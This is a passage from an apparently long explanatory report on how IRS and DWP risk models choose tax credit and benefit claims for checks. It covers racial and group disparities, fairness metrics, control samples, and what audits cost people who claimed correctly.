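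The details of the IRS's selection process are confidential, so the link between these simulations and the real system is an inference. Three findings support this inference. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. The simulated credit model produces a gap close to the real one. The IRS's actual choices also follow predicted credit overclaims much more closely than predicted total underreporting.

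### Child eligibility and hidden business income

To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer generally has to be related to the child and live with them for more than half the year. An unmarried man can't claim his partner's child from an earlier relationship, even if he pays all the household's expenses. If he claims the child anyway, he may lose the whole credit, but the error can't exceed the maximum credit, which in 2014 was $6,143 for a family with three or more children.

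Hidden income has no such ceiling. Suppose a self-employed builder earns $90,000 but reports $20,000 and so appears to qualify for the credit. The builder must repay the credit and also owes tax on the unreported $70,000. A model that predicts overclaimed credits counts only the credit, so it may rank the builder below the man who claimed his partner's child. A model that predicts total underreported tax would usually rank the builder first.

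The simulations by Elzayn and colleagues show the same difference. Among returns that the credit model selects, 33% list a dependent whom the taxpayer could not claim and 31% underreport business income. When the target is total underreported tax, 4% of the selected returns list such a dependent and 84% underreport business income.

The rates of these errors differ by race. An estimated 26.6% of Black claimants' returns listed a dependent the filer could not claim, compared with 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Underreported business income was slightly less common among Black claimants, and the difference grew with the amount underreported. About 1.0% of Black claimants were in the top tenth of business underreporters by amount, compared with 2.0% of other claimants. The shares in the top hundredth were 0.05% and 0.21%, respectively.

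Claiming an ineligible dependent is not evidence of dishonesty. The researchers did not set out to explain why these errors vary by race, but they point to lower marriage rates among Black Americans and to rules that exclude an unmarried partner's child. They also cite Michelmore and Pilkauskas (2022), who found that Black children more often live in families whose tax situation is complex or ambiguous. Congress wrote the eligibility rules, so the IRS can't remove this source of disparity by itself, but it can decide how heavily to weigh these errors when it chooses whom to audit.

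### Whether tax is owed, or how much

An agency also has to decide whether its model should predict if a return is wrong or by how much. Engineers call the first task classification and the second regression. Suppose an agency can audit 100 returns and has two types to choose from:

| Type of return | Chance of underreporting | Amount if underreported | Errors found in 100 tax audits | Tax found | Correct returns audited |
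|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple return, low income | 90% | $1,000 | 90 | $90,000 | 10 |
| Complex return, high income | 30% | $20,000 | 30 | $600,000 | 70 |

A classification model ranks the simple returns first because they are more likely to be wrong. A regression model ranks the complex ones first because they are expected to yield $6,000 each instead of $900. It finds almost seven times as much tax, but it also selects seven times as many people with correct returns for audit. The choice of model also affects how audits are distributed by income, because people with higher incomes can usually hide larger amounts. Black and colleagues examined this effect in *Algorithmic fairness and vertical equity* (2022).

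The choice of target can also change the racial gap in audits. *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a Procedurally Taxing blog post on the Stanford-led study, describes a simulation that selected returns likely to contain any underreported tax. It selected Black taxpayers at higher rates than others. The model that predicted the dollar amount underreported selected them at lower rates and found twice as much underreporting as the IRS's actual selection.

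The 44-rule scoring model predicted only whether a tax audit would change the return, not by how much. Predicting the amount would probably not have removed the gap on its own. When the target was overclaimed credits, Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that the choice between classification and regression drove the disparity. This is probably because credits are capped, so ranking by amount can't favour a few very large cases as it can with hidden income.

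### The case for auditing credits

The IRS has reasons to concentrate on tax credits. It pays a large share of them in error. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable tax breaks rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. The law requires the IRS to report on these payments, and the agency has included tax audits in its plans to reduce them. Officials also told GAO that EITC audits are narrow and quick, so the agency can do more of them.

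Elzayn and colleagues answer that the law requires the IRS to measure improper payments, which takes some random audits, but doesn't require it to favour credit errors when it selects the rest. Their simulations also keep the number of audits of EITC claimants fixed, so a high overall error rate in the programme doesn't determine which claimants to audit. Even when the model targets total tax, about 82% of the returns it selects contain an overclaimed credit, compared with 86% for the credit model.

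Returns selected by the total-tax model have an average of $2,174 in overclaimed credits, compared with $5,144 for those selected by the credit model. If Congress judges the IRS by its improper payment rate, the agency has a reason to keep targeting overclaimed credits, even though targeting total tax would find more unpaid tax. Stopping a refund before payment may also be easier than collecting a debt later. The simulations don't account for how much of the money the IRS would collect.

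A harder problem is that changing the IRS's target from overclaimed credits to total tax would make the average audit about ten times as expensive. Audits of EITC returns with substantial business income cost the IRS an average of $369.70 each, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The change would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. At those costs, the average audit would go from $33 to $345.

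The predictive models find about $4,200 in additional tax per return, far more than the additional $312 in cost, so the researchers conclude that the change would pay for itself. But if the IRS had no money for more examiners, it would have to audit far fewer claimants. Based on the averages above, the IRS would find about $178 in underreported tax per dollar spent on examiners with the credit target and $29 with the total-tax target. The $178 is probably too high, because it assumes that a brief postal check finds as much as a line-by-line research audit. Still, the argument for changing the target is much stronger if the IRS can hire examiners or make business cases cheaper to check.

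Elzayn and colleagues also tested a compromise that kept the share of audits of returns with substantial business income the same. With this limit, the total-tax target selected more Black claimants than without it, but the racial gap was still smaller than under the credit target or the IRS's actual selection. The IRS could therefore reduce the disparity somewhat without moving most of its examiners to business returns.

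### What the IRS changed

The IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparities in May 2023. The next month, Tom Hertz, an IRS researcher and co-author of the study, said follow-up research had replicated the gap and found it relatively stable over time, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Research finds algorithms unscrupulous preparers behind audit bias*.

In April 2024 GAO criticised how the IRS supervised the Dependent Database. Managers and programmers met every year to discuss the database, but GAO found no evidence that they had systematically reviewed all its rules. Some risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The documents supporting the rules also dated from 2001 and did not explain why the IRS had adopted them. IRS officials said they had regularly evaluated how well the rules performed.

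The main performance measure was the no-change rate, the share of tax audits that leave a return as the taxpayer filed it. The IRS counts a return as changed if the taxpayer never answers its letters, so a model can look accurate by selecting people who do not reply. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the rate without these cases and regularly check for bias. The IRS agreed to both, and to GAO's four other recommendations.

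The agency replaced the 44-rule scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the new model selected mostly different returns and had a lower no-change rate, but many of its cases ended because the taxpayer did not reply or sent too little evidence. GAO warned that the new model might still reflect biases, since IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond.

The IRS also designed trials of two machine learning models, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the agency's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). One model would be tested against the Dependent Database at finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits. It might make fewer mistakes about fathers and other relatives, but it has the same target, which produced a gap in the simulations even when the predictions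 were perfect.

The other model looks for overstated business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or another refundable credit. This is closer to what the Stanford-led study proposed, and the IRS conducts these audits by post, which could make them cheaper. The trial began in August 2024, and the IRS expected preliminary results no earlier than June 2025. The IRS does not appear to have published results from either trial.

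The IRS cut the number of EITC audits. The division that handles most of them started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before, and moved staff to other work. As a result, fewer Black taxpayers and fewer other taxpayers face an audit. In 2014, the audit rate was 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others. If the IRS halved both rates without changing how it chose whom to audit, the gap would shrink from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still face 2.9 times the rate of others.

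TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS planned to wait until most tax audits under the new scoring model had closed, estimate taxpayers' race from names and addresses, and compare the results with the earlier studies, but it had not decided what to do with the findings. It agreed to monitor the demographics of taxpayers selected for audit every year in a way "consistent with law and regulation". That qualification matters because President Trump had turned federal policy against disparate-impact rules in April.

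IRS officials told the inspectors that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. Which taxpayers count as similar depends on the target. Suppose two people each overclaim $3,000 in credits and one of them also hides $40,000 in income. They are equally noncompliant if the IRS counts only credits, but not if it counts all the tax they owe.

### Fewer staff since 2025

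The IRS had also planned to start 70,812 audits of people with incomes above $400,000, up from an average of 29,466 in the previous five years, according to TIGTA's *High-Income Individual Examinations Increased in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). But these audits need skilled examiners, and by March 2025 Congress had cut a ten-year enforcement fund from $45.6 billion to $3.8 billion.

The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026). Its audits collected $3.5 billion less that fiscal year, CBS News reports in *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. These losses make it harder to replace cheap mail audits of tax credits with expensive audits of business income. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest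 and poorest taxpayers in September 2026.

The cuts also affected the people who build and check the models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 77 of the IRS's 126 AI uses were still in development in June 2025. The research division had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. That division also estimates taxpayers' race, so the agency has fewer people to measure and reduce the disparity. The team that oversees AI across the agency lost more than three-quarters of its staff.

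The IRS was already failing to check whether some of its models worked. In August 2025, TIGTA (2025) recommended that the IRS use audit results to monitor and refine the AI models that select returns. The IRS agreed to do so if staffing allowed. In July 2026, the web page for GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) still listed all six of the report's recommendations as open, although its latest notes on the IRS's progress were from January 2025.

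One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for ranking returns because it may no longer have the staff to audit the returns selected. Others warned that fewer audits would leave the agency with too little data on audit outcomes to train new models or update old ones, for instance after a change in tax law.

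## Measuring how often flags are wrong, and for whom

An agency knows a lot about the cases its model flags and very little about the rest because of selective labels. A label records whether a claim was right, and the agency's own choices determine which claims get one.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and its model flags 500. Officials check those 500 and find fraud in 100, so the model's precision is 20%. The agency can't tell from these checks how much fraud the model missed. The model caught 91% of all fraud if the other 9,500 claims include 10 frauds, but only 9% if they include 1,000.

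### Checking some claims at random

To find out, the agency needs a random control sample of unflagged claims, checked as thoroughly as the flagged ones. If it checks 950 and finds fraud in 19, or 2%, it can estimate that it missed about 190 frauds in total. The model would then have caught 100 of roughly 290 frauds, or 34%.

The agency can now also calculate the false positive rate. The model flagged 400 of about 9,710 correct claims, or 4.1%. Because fraud is rare in this example, the number of missed frauds hardly affects the rate, which would be 4.0% with 10 missed frauds and 4.5% with 1,000. That number matters more where errors are common, as in Universal Credit, where DWP overpays about a fifth of claims.

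Comparing groups takes much larger samples. If members of a minority filed a tenth of the unflagged claims, about 95 of the 950 random checks would fall on them. If officials found two frauds among those 95, the group's true fraud rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 7%. The agency can check more people from small groups and weight the results, but every extra check falls on someone the model had cleared. In the original example, 931 people with correct claims already go through a check mainly so that the agency can measure its model.

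DWP samples claims at random for its national statistics. The benefits it sampled this way made up 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26, according to *Report on Accounts* by Davies (2026), who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament. But these samples don't measure fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which DWP screens with machine learning. DWP's most senior civil servant told MPs in a letter that it has no "formal random enquiry programme" for advances and infers the level of fraud from its wider statistics (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). Evidence about the model therefore has to come from its own control sample.

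### How DWP screens requests for advances

An advance is a loan, and a new claimant can borrow up to the estimated amount of their first Universal Credit payment. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

By the end of 2019, DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases of advances fraud. It put the possible loss at £98 million to £147 million, assuming an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500. In its data protection assessment, DWP attributes a later spike to the pandemic, when caseworkers stopped meeting every applicant in person.

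DWP started using the model in 2021–22, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Engineers trained it on past requests whose outcomes they knew. The model calculates the probability that each new request is fraudulent. If the probability is high enough, it flags the request, which DWP calls a referral, and an employee decides whether to approve the request before any money is paid. The campaign group Big Brother Watch estimates in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model scored about one million people in a year.

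The reviewer doesn't see the score and isn't told that the request came from the model. DWP also sends reviewers some randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk. This is good practice because reviewers who knew that the model had flagged someone might search harder for problems or refuse in cases of doubt, which would raise the model's precision even if it hadn't found any more fraud.

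Hiding the score has limits, though. Reviewers still see the claimant's details, so they can treat groups differently, as Dutch officials did when they chose which high-risk students to visit. And the department hasn't disclosed what share of the reviewers' cases are low-risk. If the share is one in fifty, reviewers have good reason to assume any case they see is suspicious.

### The 2025 fairness assessment

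DWP analysed the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025, keeping one per claimant. It calculated two ratios for each group:

referral ratio = share of the group's requests flagged ÷ share of the comparison group's requests flagged

correct-referral ratio = precision in the group ÷ precision in the comparison group

The comparison group is always the largest one. A flag counts as correct if the employee refused the advance.

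| Group | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
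| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 66 and over come from only about 0.1% of the requests. Most people that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those who can either have a younger partner or have moved over from tax credits. DWP advises caution with these figures.

Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the table because data on the others was lacking. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an earlier internal analysis had also found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

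With this many requests, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. DWP therefore also judges the size of the difference using the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. It treats the difference as small if the ratio between the two groups is between 0.80 and 1.25, and as "notable" otherwise. The upper limit is 1 ÷ 0.80, so swapping the two groups doesn't change the result.

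An auditor may reach a different conclusion, however, by comparing the shares of wrong flags instead of correct ones. For people aged 45 to 54, the correct-referral ratio of 0.86 is not notable. But if 80% of the comparison group's flags are correct, then 69% are correct for people aged 45 to 54. The share of wrong flags is then 31% for people aged 45 to 54 and 20% for the comparison group, a ratio of 1.56, which is well outside the range. If only 20% of the comparison group's flags are correct, the shares of wrong flags are nearly the same, at 83% and 80%.

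### Why two matching ratios can hide wrongful flags

DWP calls a result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. It reasons that if more of a group's requests are fraudulent, an effective model should flag that group more often and be right more often when it does. Couples and people who reported an illness passed with both ratios below 1, and people under 35 passed with both above 1. The groups aged 45 and over failed, as did non-UK nationals, whom the model flagged more than twice as often without being right more often.

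But low precision is bad for the people in a group, even when the model flags them less. Let R be the referral ratio, T the correct-referral ratio and p the precision in the comparison group. Then:

ratio of wrongful flags per request = R × (1 − T × p) ÷ (1 − p)

For couples, R is 0.83 and T is 0.24. If half of single claimants' flags are correct, the ratio of wrongful flags per request is 0.83 × 0.88 ÷ 0.5, or 1.46. Couples would then suffer 46% more wrongful flags per request than single claimants, in a comparison that DWP rated as good. If only a fifth of single claimants' flags are correct, the ratio is 0.99, so the two groups suffer about the same number. The rates are equal at a precision of about 21%, and couples suffer more wrongful flags above it. DWP published the ratios but not the precision, so nobody outside the department can be certain whether it is above or below 21%.

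The same formula gives these ratios for the other groups, leaving out the tiny group aged 66 and over:

| Group | Wrongful flags per request if p is 20% | Wrongful flags per request if p is 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.58 | 1.32 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Aged 55–65 | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| Couples | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| Reported an illness | 0.41 | 0.54 |

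DWP's test does catch the clearest problems, where the model flags a group more often and is right less often. Such a group suffers more wrongful flags whatever the precision. People aged 55 to 65, for example, suffer at least 2.8 times as many per request as people aged 35 to 44. When the model flags a group more often and is also right more often, or does both less often, one difference raises the number of wrongful flags and the other lowers it, so the result depends on the size of each. People aged 16 to 24 passed the test even though they suffer more wrongful flags per request than the comparison group at either precision in the table.

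DWP takes agreement between the ratios as a sign that the model flags a group in line with how common fraud is in that group. Precision can't show this because it covers only flagged requests. A control sample broken down by group could show it, but DWP has published only an overall result from its sample.

The department also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Someone using a stolen identity may claim to be 60 and single, so the ratios are weak evidence of who commits fraud. But the department's point doesn't excuse wrongful flags, which fall on real claimants who told the truth.

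The disparity by nationality led the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, to open a separate inquiry. The IMA closed the case in August 2026 after it saw classified information and was satisfied that "nationality, or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It concluded that EU citizens were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

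That assurance doesn't explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. The Dutch student grant rule also produced a large disparity without using origin. DWP's figure covers all foreign nationals together, so the ratio for EU citizens could be higher or lower. Publishing the EU ratio separately would answer the question more directly than listing the model's inputs.

### Equal precision and unequal thresholds

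Auditors often test for unequal treatment by comparing precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right, between groups. If an agency flags one group on weaker evidence, a larger share of that group's flags should turn out to be wrong. By this test, the model treats foreign and UK nationals alike, since its flags are about equally accurate for both.

The weakness of this test is that precision is an average over all flagged cases, while the threshold affects only the weakest ones. Statisticians call the problem inframarginality, because cases far above the margin can dominate the average. Suppose a model's scores are accurate and it flags anyone with at least a 30% risk of fraud:

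| Group | Flagged at 35% risk | Flagged at 85% risk | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100 | 100 | 60% |
| B | 180 | 20 | 40% |

Both groups face the same threshold, but flags in group B are wrong more often because fewer of its members have a very high risk. An auditor who compared precision might wrongly conclude that the agency was biased against group B. Suppose the agency then lowers the threshold to 20% for group A only and flags another 250 of its members, each with a 24% risk. Precision in group A falls to 40%, the same as in group B. The auditor would find no difference, although the agency now treats group A more harshly.

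A better test compares cases just above the threshold. DWP could publish precision for each group and score band. If foreign nationals scoring just above the threshold proved fraudulent less often than UK nationals with the same scores, the model would be overstating their risk. Few cases fall in such a narrow band, so DWP might have to combine several years of data for small groups.

Inframarginality could explain part of the gap between couples and single claimants, but the threshold limits how much. If the scores are accurate, every flagged request has a risk at least as high as the threshold, so precision can't be lower than the threshold in any group. If half of single claimants' flags are correct, only 12% of couples' flags are, so either the threshold is 12% or lower, or the model overstates couples' risk.

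### A refusal is not proof of fraud

All of DWP's correct-referral ratios depend on employees' decisions. Refusing an advance doesn't prove that the claimant intended to cheat, because the claimant may have failed to produce a convincing document. People can ask again after a refusal, which doesn't automatically end their Universal Credit claim. DWP hasn't published how many people it refused and later paid, which would help show how many refusals were mistakes. Employees can also mistakenly approve a fraudulent request.

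Such mistakes can hide a difference between groups. Suppose the model flags 100 UK nationals and 100 foreign nationals. Thirty of the UK nationals and 20 of the foreign nationals are committing fraud, and employees refuse all 50. They also refuse 10 honest foreign nationals whose identity documents they can't verify. The recorded precision is 30% for both groups, but the true figure for foreign nationals is 20%. A correct-referral ratio close to 1, like the one DWP found for nationality, therefore doesn't rule out such a difference.

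DWP also used similar judgments to build the model. It trained the model on older claims that fraud investigators had classified as fraud or not, and warned that such data might contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". If investigators and reviewers share a mistaken belief about a group, the model can reproduce the error in the investigators' classifications, and the reviewers' decisions can then appear to confirm it.

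Random sampling doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to judge each sampled case. Davies objects that, even in the national statistics, DWP sometimes blames claimants for not declaring income from other benefits, although its own records show what those benefits are. The NAO would count these cases as official error. Such overpayments came to £62 million in 2025–26 across the benefits DWP measured. For advances, DWP could have a second reviewer judge a sample of refusals and approvals without knowing the first decision, and see how often the two decisions differ.

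### Checking the claimed threefold gain

DWP describes the model as 2.9 times as effective at finding fraudulent requests as a random control sample. But that sample isn't an ordinary random selection of requests. Half of it comes from requests that the model rated high-risk and half from those it rated low-risk. Let h be the share of high-risk requests that employees refuse and l the share of low-risk requests that they refuse. In the combined sample, employees refuse (h + l) ÷ 2, so:

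gain = h ÷ ((h + l) ÷ 2) = 2h ÷ (h + l)

The gain is largest when employees refuse no low-risk requests, which makes l zero and the gain 2. A simple average of the two halves therefore can't give a gain of 2.9, unless the high-risk requests in the sample happened to be much less fraudulent than other high-risk requests.

DWP doesn't say whether it gave the low-risk half more weight, to match its share of all requests, or compared the high-risk requests with the low-risk half alone. Weighting would be the right way to estimate the result of random checks, but the choice makes little difference if the model flags only a few percent of requests. Either way, employees would refuse low-risk requests about a third as often as high-risk ones, a modest difference for a fraud model.

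DWP withholds the share of requests that the model flags, but its referral ratios imply an upper limit. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. It can't have flagged more than 100% of the older group, so it flagged at most 2.03% of the younger one. The younger group was the largest, and no other age group except the tiny oldest one had a referral ratio above 2.80, so the model must have flagged less than 4% of all requests.

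The share of all fraud that a model finds is the share of requests it flags multiplied by its gain over random selection. For this model that is less than 4% × 2.9, or under 12%. The model would miss at least 88% of fraudulent requests, leaving them to DWP's other controls. This calculation assumes that DWP weighted the control sample correctly and that refusals are a fair measure of fraud.

The gain also allows a rough guess at the model's precision. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, or at most 7.5% of the money advanced. If no more than 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a 2.9-fold gain would mean a precision of at most 22%, so at least 78% of flags would be wrong. Couples would then receive about as many wrongful flags per request as single claimants, or slightly fewer.

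The true precision could be higher, because employees may refuse requests for reasons that the fraud estimate doesn't include. DWP could settle this by publishing the model's actual precision.

### Savings, costs and retraining

Schofield told MPs in December 2025 that the model had directly saved less than £5.0 million over three years. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* gives a figure of £4.4 million. Employees refused about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, so it saved about £700 or less per refusal. Those refusals came with 28,000 wrongful flags if the model's precision was 20%, or 7,000 if it was 50%.

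The savings are small compared with the £14.6 billion that DWP has committed to save from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31, a commitment it repeated in its October answer to UK Parliament. The cost of building and running the model is unknown, and DWP didn't say whether the savings had exceeded it when a journalist asked, according to *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026). Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the same journalist that such limited savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

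DWP counters that direct savings are only part of the benefit. Checking every request by hand would be slow for claimants and expensive for the department, and doing nothing would encourage fraud. Schofield argues that DWP's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented far more fraud than the refusals show. Estimated advances fraud was between £20 million and £85 million in 2021–22 and between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25.

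Those two ranges overlap, so fraud may not have fallen. If it did, the estimates can't separate the model's effect from that of the other controls. The NAO's earlier figure of £98 million to £147 million isn't a sound baseline either, because it covered about 18 months and used a narrower definition of fraud.

The control sample of randomly chosen requests could provide better evidence. If the model and other controls deter fraudsters, the refusal rate in that sample should fall over time, as long as reviewers keep applying the same standard. DWP has collected refusal decisions on such a sample but hasn't published a series of results from it.

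DWP promised to analyse the model's fairness again after retraining it. In April 2026 the web page for DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning* still listed no results after July 2025. That month, Trendall reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment". DWP sent one to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise government spending, on 10 July 2026, and the committee published it on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

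The 2024–25 ratios predate any such retraining. When DWP compares them with newer ones, its same-direction test could mislead again. Suppose retraining cut the referral ratio for people aged 55 to 65 from 2.80 to 0.95 but left their correct-referral ratio at 0.58. Both ratios would then be below 1, so the group would pass. That would be an improvement, but if half of the comparison group's flags were correct, people aged 55 to 65 would still receive 35% more wrongful flags per request than the comparison group.

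## What a check costs people who claimed correctly

A wrongful flag may cost someone an afternoon of paperwork or a whole year's tax credit. Selection rates and false positive rates count both as one flag, so they can't show how heavily checks weigh on a group. An auditor also needs the cost of each check:

burden per person = selection rate × average cost of a check

For people who claimed correctly, the selection rate in this formula is the false positive rate. The harm from a check has four parts: delay, paperwork, money they were entitled to but lost, and benefits they later avoid claiming.

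Suppose a tax authority checks 2% of correct returns from retirees and 2% from parents. It pays the retirees' refunds before checking their returns, but freezes the parents' $4,000 refunds for six months. The parents borrow the same amount at 20% a year to cover their bills.

| | Retirees | Parents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct returns | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Returns checked | 200 | 200 |
| Paperwork per check | $100 | $100 |
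| Interest while the refund is frozen | $0 | $400 |
| Average cost of a check | $100 | $500 |
| Burden per correct return | $2 | $10 |

If one in ten of the parents never sees the letter and loses the $4,000 for good, the average cost of a check rises to $850 and the burden to $17. If another one in ten is put off claiming $4,000 the following year, these figures rise to $1,250 and $25. Even if the tax authority then halved its checks on parents, their burden would still be six times that of retirees.

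### Tax audits by post

People who claim the EITC are in much the same position as the parents in this example. About 70% of recent IRS audits were done by post, according to Elzayn and colleagues, and most postal audits of refundable credits freeze the credit until the audit ends. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) describes how these audits work.

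Four to eight weeks after receiving the return, the IRS writes to say it is holding the refund and needs documents within 30 days. A birth certificate can show how a child is related to the taxpayer, and school records can show where the child lived. If the documents aren't enough, the IRS writes again to explain what is missing. No single examiner handles the case, so any examiner can help a taxpayer who phones, but some people may find this confusing.

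If the taxpayer doesn't reply, the IRS sends more letters over about six months and then disallows the whole credit. If letters come back undelivered, it searches other records for a newer address before doing the same. Anyone who loses the credit must file an extra form to claim it again, and some tax software can't submit that form electronically.

The taxpayers Guyton and colleagues studied had average incomes of roughly $14,000 to $17,000 and claimed refunds of about $4,500 to $5,700, so a freeze held back about a third of a year's income.

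Slightly more than half of the tax audits in the study ended in disallowance because the taxpayer didn't reply or the letter never arrived. The IRS disallowed the whole credit in just over 90% of cases. Only 20% to 24% of cases ended with the IRS allowing the credit or the taxpayer signing to accept the disallowance. Most of the other taxpayers lost the credit without proving their claim or conceding that it was wrong.

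Some of them had surely claimed correctly, but nobody knows how many. The number who proved their claims is only a minimum for the number who claimed correctly. Procedurally Taxing's *How Did We Get Here* puts that minimum at 28,000 people for the 2018 tax year, or 12% of completed EITC audits, before any later changes on appeal.

### What claimants do after a tax audit

Guyton and colleagues also followed claimants for several years after their audits. The IRS picks returns partly by risk score, so a simple comparison with unaudited claimants would be misleading. But the flow of returns varies during the filing season, and the IRS audits some returns but not others with similar scores. The researchers compared about 510,000 audited returns with 981,000 similar ones that the IRS had scored but not audited.

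One year later, about 65% of the unaudited taxpayers claimed the EITC. Among audited taxpayers, the audits lowered the claim rate by about 30 percentage points. Between half and two-thirds of the drop came from people who stopped filing tax returns. Audited taxpayers' average refund was $1,700 to $1,800 lower that year. Over seven years, the loss came to $5,200 for people who had reported self-employment income and $7,000 for those who hadn't.

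Not all of this drop is a cost to people who claimed correctly. Some taxpayers learned that they didn't qualify, and other relatives claimed some of the children and received the credit instead. Counting those relatives' claims reduced the drop from about 30 percentage points to about 20. The tax records didn't show how many of the people who stopped claiming were still eligible.

The best evidence on correct claims comes from people whose credit the IRS allowed after an audit. Their claiming fell by roughly 10% the following year, compared with about 30% among people who lost the credit because they didn't reply or sent too little evidence. The 10% figure is less reliable than the overall effect, because people who win an audit may differ from others in ways that affect later claims. Still, these people had proved their case and received their money, so they are unlikely to have stopped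 claiming because they learned they were ineligible.

Tax audits also seem to deter the wrong people. In the sample, the taxpayers the IRS was most likely to audit were also the most likely to keep claiming afterwards. If the IRS's risk scores are accurate, less risky claimants were more likely to give up than the riskiest ones. However, the sample includes only the 6% of EITC claims with the highest risk scores, so even the less risky returns had shown some sign of error.

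Cases with frozen refunds account for most of the racial gap in tax audits. Even the lower estimate of that gap implies nearly six extra frozen refunds for every 1,000 Black taxpayers.

Black EITC claimants are audited at 2.9 times the rate of other claimants, so if every audit cost the same, their average burden would also be 2.9 times as high. With a loss of $1,700 per audit, for example, the average would be $51 for Black claimants and $18 for others. These amounts include credits that people had claimed wrongly, so they overstate the burden on correct claimants. But the ratio could be higher than 2.9, because Black taxpayers are less likely to reply to an audit, and not replying can cost them the whole credit.

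### How unanswered letters can shape later audits

Officials told GAO that 25% to 36% of Dependent Database audits closed without a reply each year from 2017 to 2022. The IRS counts these returns as changed and feeds past results into a planning tool that sets how many returns of each type to audit each month.

Suppose 40% of returns are wrong among both people who rarely move and people who move often, but frequent movers miss far more letters. Suppose also that people with correct returns are as likely to miss a letter as people with incorrect ones.

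| | Rarely move | Move often |
|---|---:|---:|
| Returns audited | 100 | 100 |
| Returns that are wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Taxpayers who don't reply | 10 | 50 |
| Returns recorded as changed | 46 | 70 |
| Correct claimants who lose the credit | 6 | 30 |

Frequent movers are no more likely to file incorrect returns, but they look like the better target. If the IRS shifted 50 tax audits to them, it would audit just as many correct returns as before, and the number of correct claimants who lost the credit would rise from 36 to 48. Managers would still see an improvement, because the share of audits that the IRS records as changing nothing would fall from 42% to 36%.

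GAO warned that this could happen but didn't measure whether it had. IRS officials said that in recent years they had planned audits to protect the most revenue, not to minimise the number of audits that change nothing. That may not help much, since a credit withheld from someone who never replied presumably counts as protected revenue too. The IRS already has a way to counter the problem, because its planning tool can also favour cases in which taxpayers are likely to reply.

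Some evidence points against a large effect. Officials said that earlier research hadn't found many eligible people among those who didn't reply. They also estimated that missing replies inflate the measured error rate to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. Guyton and colleagues found that about the same share of people didn't reply whether their returns had been likely or unlikely choices for an audit. Their sample covers a narrow range of risk scores, though, so it can't rule out a shift between broader types of return. The IRS could test for one directly by trying to reach a random sample of people who didn't reply and finding out whether they qualified.

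### Britain's Targeted Case Review

DWP set up the Targeted Case Review of Universal Credit in 2022. Stevens writes in *DWP's Targeted Case Review* that it built on checks of 900,000 awards that DWP had made under relaxed rules during the pandemic. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that staff had reviewed more than one million claims by March 2025. DWP wanted the equivalent of 5,930 full-time reviewers, some working for the contractor TP, and aimed to save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

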